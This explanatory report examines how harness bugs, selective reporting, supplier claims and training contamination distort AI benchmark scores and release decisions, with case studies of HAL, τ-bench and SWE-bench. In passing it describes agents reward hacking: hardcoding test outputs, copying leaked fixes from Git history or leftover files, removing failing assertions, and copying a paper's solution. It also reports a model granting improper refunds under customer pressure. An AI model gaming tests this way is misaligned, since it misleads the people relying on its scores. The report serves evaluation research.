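# How harness faults, selective reporting and supplier benchmarks weaken the evidence behind AI release decisions

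## From a test run to a release decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers run benchmarks to find out what a new model can do, and they publish many of the scores. Some scores inform a release decision, which is the choice to deploy, restrict or delay a model or, for a buyer, to adopt it. The steps between the task and the decision are the run, its grading, the analysis and the report. Each step leaves a record that the next one depends on, and together these records form an evidence chain from task to decision.

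Most of the early steps happen inside the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model, runs it, grades the outcome and stores the record. The word has two senses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates an "evaluation harness", which runs the whole test, from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", which lets a model act by handling its inputs and tool calls. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the scaffold when it lists the parts of an agent test. This report uses "harness" in the wide sense and "scaffold" for only the part that the model works through: its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Changing the scaffold changes the system being tested, whereas changing the rest of the harness may only change how the same work is graded.

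### One coding task, link by link

A hypothetical benchmark contains 200 programming tasks. In one, the model has to repair a small invoicing program that applies a discount after tax instead of before. The task's author describes the bug, supplies the program's files and a working repair as the reference answer, and writes tests that fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one.

Suppose these tests call a function named "net_total", but the task's author forgot to put that name in the description. A model that repairs the program but picks another name will fail, which lowers its score. According to Anthropic, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a similar fault, in which tests relied on file locations that the task descriptions left out. When a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts at one task, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken.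 Running the reference answer through the tests exposes many broken tasks, but it would miss the missing function name, because the author knew the name when writing that answer.

Next, the testers settle the configuration and the access conditions. The configuration is the exact system and settings under test: model version, reasoning setting (how much working the model does before it answers), scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts. The access conditions cover the endpoint through which the testers reach the model, the safeguards active during the test, the network access and the terms on which the provider can keep the testers' data.

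Part of this work is elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance a system can give. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, defines it a little more broadly in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), as bringing out ability at whatever level the purpose of the test calls for. If testers try forty prompts on all 200 tasks and report the best result, they inflate the score, because they have fitted the prompt to those tasks. The network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the held-out 20–30%. Reporting on fewer tasks makes the score less precise. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points on 200 tasks, but between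 6 and 8 points on the 40 to 60 held-out tasks.

The next step is the run, which is one attempt by one system at one task. (Interactive benchmarks also call it an episode.) The harness keeps a step-by-step log of the run, called the trajectory. If the harness fails to wipe the disk after an earlier run and a repaired copy of the invoicing program is still there, the model can copy it and pass, which raises the score. El Filali and Bedar list leftover files, cached data and contaminated databases among the causes of such errors, which can also lower scores. They also describe a fault in which the server hosting the model drops the end of an overlong prompt without any error message, so the model fails a question it never received.

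A grader decides whether the run succeeded. It can be code, another model or a person, and for the invoicing task it is the set of tests. If those tests cover only three invoices, a model can pass by writing a program that only returns the three correct totals. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, calls it cheating. Copying the leftover repair would also be reward hacking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists searching for benchmark answers online and removing failing test assertions as further examples.

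Model failures and test faults can be hard to tell apart. In a simulated flight-booking task, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged that the user got a better result.

An analyst now has to turn passes and failures into a score. Suppose the model repairs the invoicing program in 70% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Two common measures then give very different figures for three attempts:

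- pass@3, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.
- pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 0.7³, or about 34%.

El Filali and Bedar work through the same numbers for an agent that rebooks flights. Reporting the 97% to a reader who will let the model try only once overstates the score by 27 points. Over a whole benchmark, the gap is usually smaller than these formulas imply, because a model may always solve some tasks and never solve others, and extra attempts don't change the result for either kind.

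Errors can enter at the reporting stage even when every earlier record is sound. An analyst who runs all 200 tasks five times, gets scores between 57% and 63%, and reports only the 63% overstates the result. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used open-source testing library, describe steady pressure to report single runs, favourable tasks and flattering prompts. They write that the resulting numbers can be "technically accurate but misleading".

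The score is fixed by the time of the decision, but a reader can still apply it to the wrong situation. A firm that plans to run the model at a cheaper reasoning setting will probably get a lower score than the reported one. For a developer looking for dangerous abilities, the reported score can be too low. If safeguards made the model refuse half of the hacking tasks, the score underestimates what an attacker who gets past the safeguards could do.

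### Where the choices enter

Real tests can go wrong in many more places than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks models from many developers, describes them in an account of why benchmarking is hard. It divides the work into benchmark setup (prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, environment, scoring) and model access (the programming interface, the company that serves the model, and the underlying software and chips).

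Epoch AI's running example is GPQA-Diamond, a very simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four public code libraries each word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness in the model's choice of words, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread is not evidence of a real effect, and repeated runs with identical code varied about as much.

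Older models were far more sensitive to the prompt. On a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B in a fill-in-the-blank format and 72.4% when the prompt showed lettered options. The same change lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%. The choice of format therefore changed the gap between the models as well as their scores, and neither format was obviously wrong.

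For agents, which work through many steps with tools, the scaffold becomes the main influence on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using one standard scaffold for every model makes comparison easier but may hold some models back, while fitting a scaffold to each model comes closer to showing what each can do but risks tuning to the test. The environment usually matters less, unless it breaks. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. Depending on the 23 missing problems, each model's score on the full set could lie anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

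Testers have the least control over model access. MiniMax, a developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and encountered rate-limit errors, empty or cut-off answers, and output limits lower than the hosts advertised. In one case, the reasoning setting was lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, and Amazon Bedrock, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

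Most of these faults lower scores. The size of the drop in Epoch AI's figures depends partly on how it treated errors in this experiment. It retried up to three times, then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its public results page, it normally clears errors before reporting a score. OpenRouter paid for the experiments run on its platform, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

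Epoch AI ranks the scaffold first in one passage and the provider first in another. Both can be true if the scaffold matters most in agent tests and the provider matters most for open models that many companies host. More worryingly, Epoch AI observed that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Such bugs tend to disappear in the weeks after a launch, but companies often have to make release or purchase decisions before then.

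### Who acts on the scores

Developers are the first to use their own test results. Several have published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

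Under this framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI has fixed in advance the scores that would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or outside testing. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board provides oversight. No score is decisive alone, because the framework calls for a judgement on all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. That judgement should take account of any fault in the harness, which is possible only if somebody has found it.

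Elicitation matters especially when test results inform a release decision. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

OpenAI announced one such decision on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, although the tests had not shown that the model was at Critical.

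The procedure is changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that same month. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back.

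Outside evaluators test models for governments, customers or the developers themselves. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act also requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what this should involve, so the companies must decide much of it themselves.

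Buyers usually see the least of a test run. NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting guidance on benchmark testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A procurement specialist typically sees a table of scores, but not the trajectories or the grader behind the scores.

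### Three threats to the chain

If the model in the invented benchmark correctly repairs 120 of the 200 programs, its true score is 60%. If a harness fault causes 20 of those repairs to fail because function names are missing from the task descriptions, the reported score is 50%. Anyone who has the stored programs can correct the tests, grade the programs again and recover the 60%.

Selective reporting means publishing only some results, or choosing the tests, in a way that favours one conclusion. The published number is correct but unrepresentative. Suppose the developer ran five benchmarks, trailed a competitor on four and published only the fifth, where its model scored 60%. An outsider who repeats the fifth benchmark will also get 60%, and won't discover the problem without the four missing results.

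A supplier claim can be correct and representative and still mislead a reader whose conditions differ from those of the test. A supplier is anyone who provides a model, a benchmark or a test service and has an interest in the result. Its claim is any result it publishes or passes on that the reader has not measured. Suppose the 60% was measured at the highest reasoning setting with the supplier's own scaffold, and a buyer using the default setting and a simpler scaffold gets 45%. Nobody has made an error or hidden anything, but the buyer had only the 60% figure when it needed the 45%.

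A supplier's interest in a figure is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. Checking requires access, however. Biderman and colleagues point out that some models were never released in any form, so the only scores available are those the developers chose to publish. A paid interface may not provide the word probabilities that some benchmarks need, and the cost of large test suites is hardest on independent researchers. The developer's own service is often the best reference for how a model should perform, but Epoch AI notes that it often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts do, so testers with private benchmarks may prefer not to use it.

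## Runs that were never graded on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

When testers publish their stored runs, outsiders can look for faults in the harness and sometimes undo them. In 2026 an outsider did this for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public table of AI agents' scores and costs maintained by a group at Princeton University. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built HAL to make agent tests comparable, with one shared harness that would remove common implementation bugs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), they reported 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and released the trajectories.

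Yangze Liu, an outside researcher at Shandong University, audited parts of HAL and of τ²-bench, a public leaderboard for customer-service agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed results from the leaderboards' published files, without running an agent or calling a model. The audit found three errors in HAL and a set of re-grading problems in τ²-bench. None of these faults stopped the software, and each produced a believable number.

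### Why half the runs got an automatic zero

The most serious error affected TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations for a customer played by a language model. The agent has tools to read and change a booking database. The grader compares the database's final state with the state a reference solution would have produced, and checks whether the agent told the customer certain required facts.

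The grader runs only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker.

HAL ran the same models under two scaffolds, one specific to this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (the Generalist). The Generalist often finished its work without triggering either kind of ending:

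1. It works through the task in its own loop, calling tools as it goes.
2. When the loop finishes, it sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. The customer did not ask for that message, and the simulator usually doesn't answer it with the stop marker.
4. No further step follows, so the grader never compares the databases.
5. HAL stores the run with a reward of zero, exactly as it would store a failure.

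The grader did run if the Generalist had handed the customer to a human at some point in the run. Overall, the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded runs had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so they had not simply run out of steps. The Generalist's published accuracy was 0.30, so about 70% of its runs counted as failures, and roughly seven in ten of those failures were never graded.

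In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed OpenAI's o3 at 54% with one scaffold and 20% with the other, but did not show that the grader had skipped any runs. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scaffold trailed the Tool-Calling scaffold by 13 points across the nine models that HAL had run under both. A firm choosing a customer-service agent could reasonably have concluded that it should pay for a purpose-built scaffold.

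### Grading the missing runs

To grade the rest, Liu installed the version of the benchmark that HAL's setup specifies, replayed each agent's recorded tool calls against a fresh database, and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. The Generalist's accuracy over all its runs on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, because the grader had already scored nearly all its runs. The 13-point gap between the two agents on the nine shared models disappeared.

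| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
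| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The averages tie partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet does 11 points better under the Generalist. Seven of the nine models still do worse under it, by 1 to 11 points. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist runs on these tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so most of the remaining gaps could be due to chance. Liu bases the claim on the direction of the shift, which is the same for every model.

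The rise in accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43, over some 610 runs, amounts to nearly 80 additional passes, but only 23 of them are on tasks that require a change to the database. On those tasks, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 runs, the agent's tool calls include the required change, so HAL recorded solved tasks as failures.

The other passes, more than two-thirds of the gain, come from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes such a task whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent does nothing. Tool-Calling also received passes under this rule, so the corrected comparison between the scaffolds is fair on this point. But 0.43 probably overestimates how often the Generalist would help a customer. HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks also reports known grading or specification issues in 24 of the 50.

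Liu checked the replay against runs that HAL had already graded. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 graded records. Replaying only the agent's own tool calls matched the stored result in 97% of Tool-Calling's graded runs but only 84% of the Generalist's. Almost all of the Generalist's mismatches were runs that HAL's grader had passed and the replay failed. If the replay also wrongly fails some of the ungraded runs, the 0.43 figure is slightly too low by the benchmark's own rule.

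### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

HAL lists costs because Kapoor and colleagues had argued that agent benchmarks should report cost alongside accuracy. Its harness calculates them using a tracing library, which logs a separate "span" for each layer of software that a model call passes through. When a wrapper function calls the model provider's software, the library logs an outer and an inner span, both with the token count of the same response. The harness added up every span, so it counted some calls twice.

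Of the 134 runs that covered all of a benchmark's tasks and had cost logs, 70 were reported at exactly double their real cost and 46 at the correct cost. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning was listed at $149.98 for the 50 airline tasks but actually cost $74.99, and both figures are plausible. Across all the runs, the error inflated costs by 36.5%.

The harness doubled only some costs, depending on the scaffold and the provider, so it could reverse the order of two agents ranked by price. If one agent costs $60 and another $80, and the harness doubles only the first, a buyer comparing prices sees $120 against $80 and picks the more expensive agent. The HAL team had removed the duplicate calls when it prepared transcripts for its own log analysis, but not when it calculated the cost column.

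The third error recorded the grader's actions as the agent's. TAU-bench keeps a list of every action taken in its environment. The grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution through the same environment, which adds the reference actions to the list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

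This error did not change any score on the leaderboard, but anyone who counts an agent's actions from the trajectories will get the wrong total, and anyone who trains a model on them will partly be training it on the benchmark's answers. Liu's audit identified most of the graded runs by looking for the copied reference actions, since a copy in a record is evidence that the grader ran.

### Re-grading old runs

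When developers improve a benchmark's grader, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved trajectories with newer code. Liu tried it with four versions of the grader and found that re-grading can change much more than the developers intended.

The banking tasks were handled best: the developers announced a grading fix, warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable, and published a table of both. The fix still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 submissions. The developers also changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks and listed the changes, but did not warn about comparability. When Liu re-graded four older files of airline runs, 77 of 800 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, enough to reverse the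 order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Re-grading lowered the scores of four telecom files by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. The runs in these files used "solo mode", in which the agent also operates the tools that normally belong to the customer. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name, and the four files had a slightly different name. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to one of them failed. Since a recent release, the command has printed a warning for each such call and carried on, and it reported the four scores like any others. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

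Anyone who had both numbers would notice a drop from 0.99 to 0.17. The airline shifts are smaller but probably more dangerous, because a 7-point difference between two models looks like an ordinary result.

### What the maintainers changed

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. The HAL team found the same errors in its own archive and confirmed all three on October 7. By then it had also added notes to the leaderboard. In the cost note, the team explains the double counting and warns that it is uneven across rows. On the airline page, it now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. It also tells users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories before analysing what the agent did.

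HAL's numbers had not changed by November 3. The team had not recalculated the costs, and the archived records still contained the grader's actions. The team had archived HAL's code repository in July, so it is more likely to add notes than to fix the problems. Someone who downloaded the records in the summer, or copied a score into a purchasing report, won't see the notes. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was still waiting for approval.

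### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes that leaderboards publish a few extra figures that their harnesses can already calculate. The most useful is the graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader. Most readers would not have drawn conclusions about the Generalist if they had seen "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".

The fraction of runs that were graded can show that a score is unreliable, but it isn't enough to work out the correct score. Ignoring the ungraded runs would not have fixed the Generalist's score. Recorded passes made up 30% of all runs and 51% of runs were graded, so the pass rate among graded runs was about 59%. The true pass rate under the benchmark's rule was 43%, because only about a quarter of the ungraded runs passed. Runs that reach the grader can differ systematically from those that don't, so a reader without the missing grades can only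 put bounds on the score.

For costs, Liu recommends adding up only the outermost span of each call and printing the ratio of the total over all spans to that sum. A ratio of exactly two almost certainly means double counting. For trajectories, each action should carry a tag showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader produced it. Removing the grader's actions from the end of a record isn't enough, because in some of the Generalist's runs they appear in the middle.

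For re-grading, every score should be published with the exact versions of the grader and task data behind it. A re-grade should include each task's result before and after, and should stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original. τ²-bench already did part of this for banking, and its 2.0.0 release shows old and new results on separate tabs. Liu also wants leaderboards to include a list of known errors in the downloadable archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the corrections.

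These checks take little effort to run, but Liu designed them around four known errors, so a harness could pass all of them and still have a different fault.

### How far the evidence goes

The audit covers two leaderboards and has a single author, Liu, who posted a correction on November 2. In the September report, Liu counted a run as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record, and so missed 73 Generalist runs where they came in the middle. HAL confirmed the three errors before the correction, so its confirmation is good evidence that they exist but weaker evidence of their exact size. The τ²-bench maintainers have not confirmed the audit's findings about their benchmark.

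Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because the causes are common. Many interactive benchmarks grade a run only when it ends, and each new scaffold can end runs differently. The argument is reasonable, but two leaderboards are too few to show how often such errors occur.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), by Junjie Chen of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, found an error in the opposite direction. The study examined 4,320 runs with four agents and 30 retail tasks on τ-bench, the benchmark family that HAL used. Chen's harness graded each run after the conversation had closed. By then, τ-bench's reward function had already replayed the reference solution in the database without restoring the agent's version. The harness therefore compared the reference solution with itself, and nearly every run passed the database check.

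When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, the number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No run changed from a failure to a pass. The error had also distorted the ranking, adding 34 points to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score but only 24 or 25 to those of Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from a narrow first place to third, behind the two Qwen models, though the data don't show which of those two is better.

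Chen's result is not fully independent of Liu's, because both involve the same τ-bench function, which replays the reference solution in the agent's own environment. Chen says τ-bench's own software is unaffected because it reads the grade before the damage occurs. The false passes arose only when Chen's harness read the database a second time.

The study also offers a general way to test a grader before anyone relies on it. Chen wrote eight checks. Three give the grader a case with a known answer. For example, it must pass the reference solution and fail a run that accomplishes nothing. The other five check that grading leaves the environment unchanged and doesn't depend on the order of the runs. Chen then planted faults in graders, and the checks caught 54 of 57 distinguishable cases. All three misses were the same fault, a grader that hides its internal errors. Since Chen invented the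 faults, the detection rate may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. An attempt to apply the method to a second benchmark failed.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem extends beyond τ-bench. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks for whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Where a fair comparison existed, they measured score inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, the grader gave an empty submission full marks, and the inflation was 1.00, the largest possible. In the other four comparisons, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.86.

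Those figures describe five selected cases. The share of trajectories with a problem ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on Frontier Science, where agents mostly found and copied the source paper's solution. Copying a solution is a different problem from a harness error. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only trajectories that already seemed suspicious, so the rates for those benchmarks can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. Some of the team work at Tencent, whose internal test suites showed almost no problems, a result outsiders cannot easily check.

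Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe another false pass, in a harness they built to test agents on machine-learning research. A mismatch between parts written in two programming languages made the harness record every script failure as a success. Their unit and integration tests missed the problem, and they found it only by going through the database. This is one anecdote about one harness, but it shows that ordinary software testing can miss such errors.

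In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong more broadly, across 57 open-source harnesses. They used language models calibrated against human labels to classify 16,560 problems and requests that users had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Scoring errors made up only 8.3% of these, while missing features, poor documentation and missing input checks together made up 61.7%. Among the reports about the scoring stage, however, calculation mistakes were the largest category, at 25.9%.

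The 8.3% is little reassurance, because users report only what they notice, and a crash is far easier to notice than a plausible wrong score. Zhao and colleagues point out that harness faults can appear as small shifts in an average instead of a failed test. Few harnesses help users spot such shifts. Only 22.8% report any uncertainty around their scores, and 8.8% warn when a score drops between runs.

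### Reading the logs

All of the errors in HAL were invisible in the scores but could be found in the stored records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), several of whom also built HAL, make this their main argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced during a test. They cite earlier cases where it exposed grading faults. In one, an overly strict rule had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results.

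Their main example is again TAU-bench Airline, with 13 models and a simple tool-calling scaffold. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two judge models the full log and the reference answer, but not the recorded result, and asked whether the run should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average chance of succeeding in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

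The average on the 25 excluded tasks works out to under 2%. Removing tasks that nearly all agents fail always raises the average, whatever the reason for the failures. The claim that the benchmark underestimated the agents therefore depends on the manual check, which linked the failures to contradictory policies, unclear instructions and database or grading errors.

Reading the logs can also uncover problems that don't show up in a correct score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the remaining tasks. But when the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A company would want to know that before deciding whether to use either model with customers.

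Log analysis at scale relies on judge models, which themselves need checking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that evaluators should compare the judge's labels with human ones on logs they did not use to write the judge's instructions. A judge can still make errors. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science trajectories, the judge used by Shao and colleagues was right in 29 of the 31 cases it flagged but missed 9 of the 38 real ones.

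Log analysis also depends on what the testers kept and which runs they read. Kirgis and colleagues studied a tool-calling scaffold, so their analysis would not have revealed the Generalist's missing grades. The same method probably would have revealed them if applied to the Generalist, because the judges would have found successful runs with a recorded reward of zero. But HAL's stored action lists mixed the agent's actions with the grader's, so a judge that read only those lists could have credited an agent with a solution it never attempted.

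## Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

The errors on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard came from the harness, which left half of one agent's runs ungraded. In SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether models can repair software, many of the errors are in the tasks. OpenAI created one version of this benchmark and recommended another, but withdrew its support for both in 2026.

### How hidden tests grade a fix

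SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. It doesn't see the tests that will grade the change. OpenAI, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, describes two kinds:

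- Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether the model resolved the issue.
- Other tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the model broke nothing else.

The model succeeds only if its solution passes every test of both kinds. This makes grading easy and repeatable, but the developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, and they may not suit a different solution.

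One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram maker read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", and their tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue describing the task. A model that wrote a working fix but called its function "read_type_hint" would fail, because the test file would stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

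The opposite fault lets a model pass by copying the answer. Projects keep their code in Git, which records each saved change as a commit. Suppose a user reports a bug in March and a developer fixes it in April. A tester resets the files to their March state but leaves the April commit in the project's history. The model can list the commits, find the one that mentions the bug, copy the fix and pass every test without diagnosing the bug itself.

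Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would not merge many pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that pass the tests. METR paid maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review changes written by five models, along with the original human fixes. The sample covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

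### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. It had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

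OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 49 of them, the tests required implementation details that the description left out, as in the pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention. For example, one developer's change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

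The 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because it applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't be rejecting most correct fixes, but they could be too lenient. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

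If nobody could solve the 82 problems legitimately, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model was already at 80.9%.

### Answers learned in training

OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model's training data evidently included information about the fix, which let it meet a requirement that it could not have worked out from the issue.

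Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Training exposure on this scale could easily decide which of two leading models ranks higher. The comparison doesn't prove that exposure caused the rise, since a model may guess some hidden requirements and older models may also have known some of the answers.

OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination, meaning test material in their training data. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem, including the original fix, and had it prompt each model for up to 15 rounds. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or problem statements word for word. When asked for one problem by its identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview returned the description and the exact code change.

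The questioner knew the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had a second model check whether this had happened in the strongest cases. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published no count of contaminated problems for each model and no estimate of the points gained, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score.

### A repository that held later fixes

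IQuest-Coder, an open model with 40 billion parameters, attracted attention in early 2026 by beating much larger competitors on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a developer known as Xeophon then found the complete Git history in the test environment, including commits made after the issues. The model had read some of the solutions there. This was plausibly an honest mistake, since IQuest-Coder's developers had published the test trajectories themselves.

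According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a small technology site, IQuest-Coder's developers had used outdated copies of the test environment, and the model's score fell from 81.4% to 76.2% when they reran the test in the official one. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower figure. The original score would have been the highest among the models the report lists for comparison, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. At 76.2%, IQuest-Coder is behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and level with Gemini 3 Pro.

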